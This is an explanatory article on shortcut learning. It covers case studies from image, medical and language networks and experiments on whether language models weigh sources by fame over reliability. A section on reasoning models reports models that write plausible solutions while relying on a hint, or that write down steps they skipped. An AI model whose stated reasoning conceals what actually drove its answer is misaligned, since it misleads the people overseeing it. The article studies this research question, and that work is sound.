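# Shortcut learning in language models and the case of popularity taken for trustworthiness

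## What a shortcut is and how it differs from the intended signal

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its task using an easy cue that usually accompanies the right answer, instead of the property its designers meant it to use. (A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that training fits to examples.) Shortcut learning matters for language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because many now answer questions using internet sources, and some sources deserve more weight than others.

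Suppose a user asks a language model for a figure and then mentions that a news site gives a different one. The model changes its answer a lot if the site is famous but hardly at all if it is obscure. The size of the change may depend on how accurate the two sites are, or only on how well known they are. After a large experiment, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) raised the second possibility in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, though only as a suspicion that models may learn popularity as a proxy for trustworthiness.

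In this example, the site's reliability is the *intended signal*, the property the designers want the model's decision to depend on. The fame of its name is a *surface proxy*, a cue that is easy to detect and tends to accompany reliability but isn't the same thing.

### Decision rules that pass one test and fail another

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats a trained network as a decision rule, a fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and sorts the possible rules into nested groups. Only some rules give the right outputs on the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning they fit accidents of the training examples and fail on new examples of the same sort. The rest also work on new examples from the same distribution, which are examples that arose and reached the dataset in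 the same way as the training data. A shortcut is a rule that works on these new examples but fails when the data differs systematically from the training data, while the intended solution works in both cases.

To show the difference, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore sort the pictures correctly by shape, position or number of white pixels. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than chance, which showed that it had relied on position.

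An ordinary held-out test could not have exposed the network's reliance on position. For such a test, researchers split their examples at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other, so both parts contain the same regularities. If position predicts the category in the training part, it also does so in the test part, and a network that uses position scores the same as one that uses shape. A larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the difference, since it would only measure that score more precisely.

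D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a practical problem. They repeatedly trained networks for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. The networks did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe one aspect of behaviour. Networks from the same recipe can therefore contain different shortcuts, and we cannot tell which from their held-out scores.

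Definitions of a shortcut differ in which cases they cover. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that predict how well an algorithm will do on a given problem, splits the input into a core feature and a spurious feature. The spurious feature must add information about the right answer beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not in later use. By this standard, position in the pictures of stars and moons would not qualify, because shape alone already settles the category, yet the network used position. D'Amour and colleagues make a similar distinction. In some tasks the misleading cue improves the score on data like the training data, so the best-scoring network has to use it, while in others the cue is superfluous and the network may or may not learn to use it. The distinction also applies to news sources, where a well-known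 name may or may not add to what else a model has learned about a site.

### Clever Hans

Psychologists had met the same difficulty a century earlier with Hans, a horse owned by the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten. Hans appeared to read, do sums and tell the date by tapping his hoof. A commission examined the horse in September 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans* (published in German in 1907), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the later experiments that explained the performance.

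At every public success, somebody who knew the answer stood where the horse could see him. This stayed true when the audience proposed new sums, so the demonstrations had the same weakness as a held-out test. Pfungst therefore tested Hans both with and without someone present who knew the answer. When he showed Hans cards with numerals, 98% of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, and 8% of 49 were right if nobody present did. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the result. Pfungst alternated the two procedures so that tiredness could not explain the failures.

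Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. When he certainly could not see the questioner, 2 of his 35 answers were correct. When he could see the questioner despite the blinders, 89% of 56 were correct, which rules out discomfort from the blinders as the cause of his errors. Close observation showed that questioners unknowingly bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. At the expected number they raised their heads with a tiny jerk, also without being aware of it, and he stopped.

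Pfungst finally gave the cue at the wrong moment on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the horse had tapped 14 times, and the horse answered 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind had similar results. They are stronger evidence than the horse's failures when the questioner didn't know the answer. Those failures could have had many causes, but tapping 14 for 3 plus 4 shows that the horse was following the questioner's head movements.

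Such a *cue-conflict test*, in which the proxy and the intended signal point to different answers, is still the main way to find shortcuts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies it to robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions. In training, instruction A always comes with visual cue A and instruction B with visual cue B. The test swaps the cues. If a robot receives instruction A with visual cue B and carries out task B, it has followed the image. The equivalent for text is what D'Amour and colleagues call a contrastive evaluation, in which the researcher changes one element of an input, such as the name of the source, and compares the two outputs.

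Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that researchers still have no single formal definition of a shortcut. Some define it by failure on different data, some by the lack of a causal link between cue and answer, and some by how easily a small change to the input disrupts it. Li, Gai and Zhang propose a numerical measure of the conflict between cues. It can be calculated, for example, for an imaginary model that labels news sites "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" based only on fame, when the true label depends on reliability.

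When two sites are equally reliable but differ in fame, their true labels always agree, but a model that responds only to fame never gives them the same label. The model's rate of agreement minus the true rate is therefore 0 − 1 = −1. When two sites are equally famous but differ in reliability, the true labels never agree and the model's always do, which gives 1 − 0 = 1. Li and colleagues define the shortcut bias as half the difference between the two results, which here is (1 − (−1)) / 2 = 1, the highest possible value. A model that responds only to reliability gets 0 on both sets and has a bias of 0.

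### Training, prompts and changes of answer

The example of the labelled news sites is simpler than real language model training, because nobody trains a language model mainly to label sources. Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the network processes a huge body of text and, at each point, predicts the next word or part of a word. The procedure compares each prediction with what actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. As *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) points out, the resulting function may track relevant features of the text or spurious correlations in it. *Fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training on selected examples or human preferences, then turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

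Next-word prediction rewards a model for using any cue that improves its predictions. Designers may want the model to weigh sources by their accuracy, but the pretraining objective does not specify this, and a good score on unseen text does not prove that the model does it.

After training, users steer the model through the *prompt*, the text they give it as input. To study the effect of sources, researchers ask the model a question with a numerical answer and record the reply, the *prior answer*. Then they tell the model that a named source gave some other number, ask again, and record the *posterior answer*. The *belief update* is the distance between the two answers. If the model first answers 40, is told that a news site put the figure at 80, and then answers 50, the update is 10. "Belief" here means only an answer that can be measured.

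### Popularity, exposure and reliability

*Popularity* is how widely people know or use a source. Researchers measure it by page views, followers, circulation or incoming links; Ashkinaze and colleagues used scores from Open PageRank, which ranks websites by the links that lead to them. *Exposure* is how often a source's name occurs in the text on which a model trained. The two usually rise together, but a site that became popular after the training text was collected has little exposure, and a notorious outlet that thousands of articles criticise has more exposure than its readership would suggest. Unless the prompt supplies information about a source's popularity, that popularity can affect the model's answer only through traces in the training text, the most obvious of which is how often the name occurs.

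*Reliability* is how accurate a source's reporting is, and it is the hardest of the three to measure. Most studies use ratings by experts or fact-checking organisations. Ashkinaze and colleagues used a single score that combines several such ratings, which reduces the influence of any one rater but does not remove the difficulty. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of news brands in models that process images and text, uses ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. It treats them as one professional standard, open to dispute and centred on the English-speaking world, rather than as the truth about any outlet. When a model disagrees with such ratings, the ratings themselves may account for part of the difference.

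*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) avoids both names and ratings by describing an anonymous source in the prompt and stating that independent checks found its earlier reports accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. This gives the model the intended signal directly, without a famous name to compete with it. But real sources seldom come with a checked record, so success on such prompts would not show that a model can work out reliability from a name.

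A *trust judgement* is any output that shows how much weight a model gives to a source. It may be a stated rating, a choice between sources, or a change of answer after a source has made a claim. These measures can disagree. For example, a model may rate a site as poor and still move its answer a long way towards the site's claim. Ratings show what information about a source the model can produce when asked, while choices and changes of answer show whether that information affects its decisions.

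### Rank correlation

Studies of belief updates usually report a *rank correlation*, which measures how well two orderings agree. The common version, Spearman's, replaces each value with its rank. The result ranges from +1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order), with 0 meaning no tendency either way. When no values are tied, the formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks.

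Here are five invented news sites, with the rank of each value in brackets:

| Site | Reliability score | Monthly visits | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 (1) | 5 million (4) | 3 (4) |
| B | 0.80 (2) | 90 million (1) | 9 (2) |
| C | 0.65 (3) | 40 million (2) | 12 (1) |
| D | 0.50 (4) | 1 million (5) | 1 (5) |
| E | 0.30 (5) | 20 million (3) | 6 (3) |

The reliability and update ranks differ by 3, 0, 2, 1 and 2. The squared differences add up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / 120 = 0.1. The visit and update ranks differ only for B and C, by one place each, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the correlation between update size and reliability *source discernment*. In this example it is close to zero, while the updates closely follow popularity.

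Five sites are far too few to support a conclusion. The example also works only because popularity and reliability are nearly unrelated in it (ρ = 0.2). If the most visited sites had also been the most reliable, both correlations would have been high and nobody could have told the two explanations apart.

### When an error is evidence of a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, says that a misleading correlation in the data makes a shortcut possible, but the shortcut exists only if the model bases its decision on that correlation. The survey adds that the task determines which cues are misleading. If the question is which news site most people read, popularity is the intended signal and there is nothing wrong with relying on it.

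A wrong answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a model used a shortcut. A model that gives too much weight to a poor source may have no information about that source, or may tend to accept whatever the user reports. *When Listening Becomes Easier* accounts for this by including in its shortcut rate only the trials in which the robot attempts the task that the visual cue suggests. A right answer is also weak evidence that a model used the intended signal, as the case of Hans showed. Confidence does not help distinguish these cases either, since *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that spurious associations in training text can lead language models to make confident and consistent errors.

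Geirhos and colleagues recommend that, by default, researchers not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance. This is sound advice about claims of ability, but a possible shortcut is not evidence that the network uses one. For example, a model that has little information about obscure sites, and discounts them for that reason, would also make small updates on their claims. To distinguish this from a response to fame itself, a researcher needs sites whose reliability the model can rate accurately, including famous sites that are unreliable and obscure sites that are reliable, and has to attach the same claim to each in turn.

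## Case reports: shortcuts found in image and text networks

The best-documented shortcuts come from networks that do a single job, such as naming the object in a photograph or finding pneumonia on an X-ray. Most of these cases date from 2018 to 2020 and involve networks far smaller than today's language models. They are still useful because the researchers could examine both the network and its training data, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial chatbot.

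### Texture instead of shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether four networks that sort photographs into categories relied on texture, such as fur or the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers once assumed that image networks did the same. The four were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up a decision from patterns in small patches of the image, and all were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

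The researchers used software that repaints one image in the style of another to make 1,280 pictures, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started only from images that all four networks classified correctly. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture and were excluded from the percentages. Among the remaining answers, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network of the period, chose the texture 77.9% of the time, and the other three networks did so 57.1% to 82.8% of the time.

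To see how much accuracy depended on texture, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right category among its five best guesses for 92.9% of ordinary photographs but only 16.4% of repainted ones. Repainting makes any picture harder to recognise, but this explains only part of the drop, because the same type of network reached 79.0% after training on repainted pictures. The repainted pictures therefore still contained usable shapes, but a network can classify most ordinary photographs without using shape. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of an object, still scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs.

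Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They object that a picture with two conflicting cues forces a choice, so they suppressed shape, texture and colour separately to measure how much the networks depended on each. They found no inherent texture bias. A cue-conflict test shows which cue a network usually follows when two disagree, but the network could still make good use of the other cue when it is the only one available. Similarly, a language model that favours a famous source over a reliable one could still make good use of reliability when the sources are equally famous.

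### Hospital traces in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained CNNs to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from two hospital systems with very different patients. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the X-rays carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. A network that could identify where an X-ray came from therefore had a good predictor of the diagnosis that didn't depend on the appearance of the lungs.

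The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third system in Indiana. It also did worse when tested on each original hospital separately, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, probably because knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients who all come from it. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set from both hospitals.

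A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from either of the two systems. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but most parts of the image contained some information about where it was taken.

These results don't prove that the pneumonia network used the hospital's identity, since Indiana's patients differed in other ways and only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the standard test, which used X-rays from the same two hospitals, and 0.732 in Indiana. When the training data strongly linked hospital and disease, with pneumonia in 9.9%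 of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the standard test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Several teams trained them on X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector, with positive images mostly from figures in scientific papers and negative images from the NIH. The detector did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

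Maps of the image regions that most influenced the output often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers' influence by swapping them between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-ray. The logarithm of the odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the infected patient and rose by 13.85 for the uninfected one, an increase in the odds of about a million times. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This is the same kind of evidence as Pfungst's wrongly timed head movements, although the published numbers come from a single pair of X-rays.

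DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. Infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently in the Spanish data as well, so the network could still benefit from this cue. They concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of the disease.

### Half of the input is enough

In *natural language inference*, a network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed that a network can often find the answer from the hypothesis alone, even though the task is to judge it against the premise.

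The cue came from how people had written the examples. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, paid workers were given a premise and wrote one hypothesis that it entailed, one that contradicted it, and one that was neutral. To contradict a premise, they often added "no" or "nobody". To write an entailed sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal", and to write a neutral one, they added a purpose or a reason. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged the switch to "animal", because their example turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors".

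Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier without giving it the premises. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3% on SNLI. They divided the test sets into an easy part, which this classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference networks scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

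The classifier's score shows only that the shortcut was available. The gap between the easy and hard parts is better, though not conclusive, evidence that the full networks used it, since hard examples may be difficult for other reasons. These networks must also have used something besides the habits the simple classifier picked up, because 72.7% is far above chance.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset designed to be more demanding, shows why a low score needs the same care. In its second round, the language network RoBERTa scored 42.6% with the hypothesis alone and 43.3% with both sentences, so adding the premise barely changed its score. RoBERTa was able to compare two sentences, since after the same training it scored 47.0% on SNLI with the hypothesis alone and 83.5% with both, but the new test was too hard for it.

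### Word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) looked for a different shortcut in the same task. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, the label in MultiNLI is usually entailment. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit this rule and 261 that broke it. The rule ignores word order, so it gives the wrong label when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor."

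The HANS test has 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. BERT, then a leading language network, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was right in 95% of the general overlap cases where the rule worked, but only 16% of those where it failed. Where the narrower versions failed, its accuracy was 4% and 16%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so BERT's errors were systematic. Three older networks did even worse on most types of cases where the rules failed.

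The difficulty of the sentences can't explain this one-sided pattern. Paid online workers were right 75% of the time when the correct answer was entailment and 77% when it wasn't, so their errors didn't follow the overlap rule.

BERT also failed every time the two sentences swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Because other experiments had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, McCoy and colleagues mainly blamed the training examples, which did little to train BERT to use this information for inference. When they added HANS-like examples to the training set, BERT got almost every HANS case right.

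### An argument task without the argument

The third language case is again about BERT, whose score on the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task seemed too good. In this task, a network reads a claim and a reason and chooses which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77%, three percentage points below the score of people without training in the task.

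Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, traced this score to cue words in the warrants, of which "not" was the strongest. They measured each word's *coverage*, the share of items in which it appears in just one of the two warrants, and its *productivity*, the share of those items in which that warrant is correct. With two options, a word is useful if its productivity is above 0.5. For "not", coverage was 0.64 and productivity 0.61 over the whole dataset.

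BERT must have combined many weak cues, although people often retell this case as if it had only looked for "not". On the test items, "not" had a coverage of 0.77 and a productivity of 0.52. A rule that picks the warrant with "not", and guesses when that doesn't decide the matter, would be right in 0.77 × 0.52 + 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.52 of cases, which is too low to explain BERT's score. Niven and Kao also found that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler networks did.

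They showed this in two ways. First, they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, and its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason gained four points and adding the claim gained two, which together account for the rest of the 77%. Second, they added a copy of each test item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became correct. Each word in the warrants then appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

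Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The evidence for this is strong for this dataset, but the training set had only 1,210 items, which may have been too few for BERT to learn the intended task. In 5 of 20 runs, BERT failed to learn the training examples at all.

### Shortcuts picked up from the prompt

In all these cases, the networks learned the shortcut during training, which adjusted their parameters. Large language models can also pick up a shortcut from a prompt through *in-context learning*, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters.

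Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, tested whether language models rely on shortcuts in their prompts, using tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative. They gave the models four solved examples and added a trigger, either a common word or a neutral sentence such as "This is a shortcut", to the examples with one label. Then they added the same trigger to test reviews with the opposite label, so a model that relies on the trigger instead of the review will give the wrong label.

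The table gives accuracy on SST2, a set of film reviews, for two sizes of GPT-2 and four sizes of OPT (B stands for billions of parameters).

| Model | No trigger | Word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 base | 50.2% | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 63.3% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| OPT 1.3B | 90.1% | 84.3% | 68.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 86.1% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| OPT 6.7B | 93.5% | 85.0% | 69.9% |
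| OPT 13B | 96.0% | 75.4% | 62.3% |

GPT-2 large scored far below the 50% expected from guessing, which shows that it followed the trigger. When Tang and colleagues put the trigger in the examples but left the test reviews unchanged, accuracy usually changed by less than five points, so the trigger's presence in the examples did not by itself explain the low scores. Marking just one of the eight examples lowered accuracy more than marking four did.

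Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more prone to such shortcuts, but their results support this only in part. GPT-2 large lost far more than GPT-2 base on the film reviews, but on product reviews the two lost similar amounts with the sentence trigger, 49.7 and 42.5 points. Among the OPT models, the largest lost the most on the film reviews, but the losses of the smaller three did not follow model size. On the product reviews, the largest OPT model lost 34.6 points with the sentence trigger and the smallest lost 49.8.

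In 2024, Yuan and colleagues combined several such tests into the Shortcut Suite, which covers six types of cue, including word overlap and negation. The chatbots of that time still lost accuracy when the cues were misleading. Larger models were again more likely to follow the cues when answering directly or from a few examples. Asking a model to write out its reasoning first reduced the problem. The models also tended to be overconfident in their answers.

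In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib and colleagues found that models can also rely on a cue that is harder to notice, the grammatical pattern of a question. Training questions on one subject often share a pattern, and a model can learn to link the two. This link can then override what the words mean. The researchers first produced the effect in OLMo-2 models with invented training data, where it lowered accuracy on factual questions, and then found signs of it in existing models, including GPT-4o. For research on sources, this means that the wording of a question, as well as the name of the site, can influence the answer.

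### Reasoning models and agents

Newer models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and many can call tools such as a search engine. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. Such a model can take a shortcut by misusing a cue when it chooses a tool or skips a step, as well as when it gives the final answer.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes how agents chose between tools when they could search for facts or run Python code. During training, some of the factual questions, for which searching was useful, contained a meaningless label that suggested web search. At test time, the researchers added the label to maths problems, for which searching was not useful. The measure of unnecessary searches rose by 39.2 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and by 19.9 on the harder DeepMath. A label in a prompt can thus have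 much the same effect as a label in an X-ray.

The reverse experiment mostly failed to produce a shortcut. After training with code-related labels in maths problems, the agents hardly ever ran extra code on factual questions with the same labels, and the largest increase was 3.8. The training data was just as unbalanced as before, but the agents had steadily improved at factual questions during training and barely improved at maths. A cue that predicts the right action therefore does not always produce a shortcut.

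Written reasoning can also hide a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as using a hint or loophole while still writing a plausible solution. To identify it, the researchers remove the hint and ask again. They count the written reasoning as a shortcut if the answer was right with the hint and is wrong without it. This test is practical, but a model's answers can vary between attempts, so some of these changes may occur by chance.

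*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) examines skipped steps in models trained on invented arithmetic problems. The models had to calculate a − b, multiply the result by c, and give the remainder after division by 38. The first step matters less for some values of c. If c is 0, the answer is always 0, and if c is 19, the answer is 0 whenever a − b is even. On problems with such values, the trained models relied more on skipping the first step. This resembles the inference networks that ignored the premise, except that these models still wrote down the step they had not used.

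In all three of these 2026 studies, the researchers supplied the cue themselves, through a label, a hint, a faulty check or a choice of numbers. The experiments show that reasoning and reinforcement learning don't remove models' long-standing tendency to rely on shortcuts. The experiments don't measure how often ordinary training data contains a cue that a model will adopt.

### How common shortcuts are

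Case reports show that shortcuts exist and that networks using them can pass standard tests, but they do not show how common shortcuts are. Researchers usually look for a shortcut where they already suspect one, and a spectacular failure is probably easier to publish than a search that finds no shortcut. Estimating the rate would require counting those searches too, and few studies do.

*Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites one such count, by Poliak and colleagues. On six of ten inference datasets, models given only the hypothesis did better than always choosing the most common label. This counts the datasets that contained a shortcut, but doesn't show how many networks used it.

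*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness or contrast between infected and uninfected patients. It finds them only in COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled. The other three collections, curated by medical professionals, could still contain shortcuts based on other cues. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second detector using positive images from one of those three, BIMCV, and negative images from a different collection. The detector still did badly at new hospitals, and combining the two collections may have created the problem.

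Zech and colleagues found a significant drop in performance at a new hospital in three of five comparisons. They may have missed other drops because the Indiana data contained so few cases of pneumonia.

These counts measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. None of them concerns the popularity of sources. A single model that treats a famous but unreliable site as trustworthy would prove that a popularity shortcut is possible. To find out whether models generally behave this way, researchers would have to test many models on many sites and include the negative results.

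## Theory and toy experiments: why training settles on the easier cue

In many of the cases above, the training data also contained the intended signal, and the network could have learned to use it. BERT, for example, could tell subjects from objects but still labelled sentence pairs by word overlap. To explain this, researchers use tasks so small that they can follow every step of training. They have found that a network can rely on an easy cue over one that predicts the answer better, at least for a while. They disagree about why this happens and when the network comes to rely on the better cue.

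### One step of training with two cues

Neural networks usually learn by *gradient descent*. A *loss function* assigns each prediction a number, with higher numbers for worse predictions. Training repeatedly changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. The *learning rate*, k, sets the size of these changes.

*Logistic regression* is one of the simplest models that learn this way. It multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative.

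Suppose the right answer y is +1 or −1, and the model receives two cues. Cue r always equals y. Cue s equals 3y in 90% of cases and −3y in the rest. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, describe the same task for any size of s and any rate of agreement between s and y.

The *margin* m is y times the model's total, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). One step of gradient descent changes each weight by k times the average of (y × cue) / (1 + e^m). If both weights start at zero, m is 0 for every example and the denominator is 2. The weights after one step are:

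- for r, k × 1 / 2 = 0.5k
- for s, k × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) / 2 = 1.2k

When the cues conflict, s contributes 3 × 1.2k = 3.6k towards the wrong answer and r contributes 0.5k towards the right one, so the model gets every conflict case wrong even though r is a perfect cue.

The size of s matters twice, because it makes the weight on s grow faster and then multiplies that weight. If s had size 1, its weight would be 0.4k and the model would follow r from the first step. At size 3, the model would follow s after the first step even if s agreed with y only 56% of the time.

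### What longer training changes

The table continues the calculation with k = 0.1, using the average over all examples at each step.

| Steps | Contribution of r | Contribution of s | Margin on conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.51 | −1.21 |
| 30 | 0.64 | 1.78 | −1.13 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.45 | +0.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 1.13 | +2.86 |

The model's accuracy stays at 90% until just before step 100, when it starts to get the conflict cases right. After that, the contribution of r grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3. The contribution of s settles near 1.1.

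The correction depends entirely on the conflict cases. If s agreed with y 99% of the time, the correction would take well over a thousand steps. If s always agreed with y, no example would favour one cue over the other, and s would keep contributing nine times as much as r however long training lasted.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that when a straight boundary can separate the two categories, gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the *max-margin* solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In the two-cue task, this solution gives r a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0, so a model that reaches it ignores the misleading cue, as Nagarajan and colleagues point out. The two-cue task can therefore explain a temporary shortcut, but not one that survives very long training.

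### Simplicity bias

In practice, the intended signal is often more complicated than the shortcut. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures the simplicity of a cue by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate two categories. A linear cue needs one piece, because all positive examples lie on one side of a point and all negative examples on the other. In the paper's more complex cues, the categories alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

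In one dataset, every example had a linear cue and many five-band cues, and each cue predicted the label perfectly. To find out which cues the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled the values of some cues among the examples. Shuffling the linear cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others had no effect, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the five-band cues, since they reached 100% accuracy after the researchers removed the linear cue.

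Shah and colleagues found the same preference in pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones always appeared with trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, scored 95.4% when it had to use the vehicle.

In their strictest test, a network could reach at most 95% accuracy using the simple linear cue, but 100% using any one of the seven-band cues. Small networks still relied only on the linear cue and scored 94% to 95% on new examples. They scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had fitted most of the ambiguous ones in some way that did not carry over to new data.

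Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output) will rely on a linear cue instead of a three-band cue. But they could define "simple" exactly only because they built the cues themselves. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature, so it relied on partly artificial data. It is not obvious how to count the pieces of a boundary between reliable and unreliable news sites.

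### Gradient starvation

Another possible explanation comes from the formula for a training step, which divides each example's effect on the weights by 1 + e^m, where m is the example's margin. The effect therefore shrinks as the margin grows. Once a network uses one cue to get an example right with high confidence, that example hardly affects the weights of any other cue.

In the two-cue task, the weight of r initially grows by 0.5k per step. By step 30, its growth has fallen to about 0.15k per step, because the model already gets nine out of ten examples right by using s. This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term to describe how the most frequent features slow the learning of the least frequent ones.

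Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features that differ in strength. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength.

They also trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly so that a straight line could pass through a narrow gap between the crescents, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard ways of preventing overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

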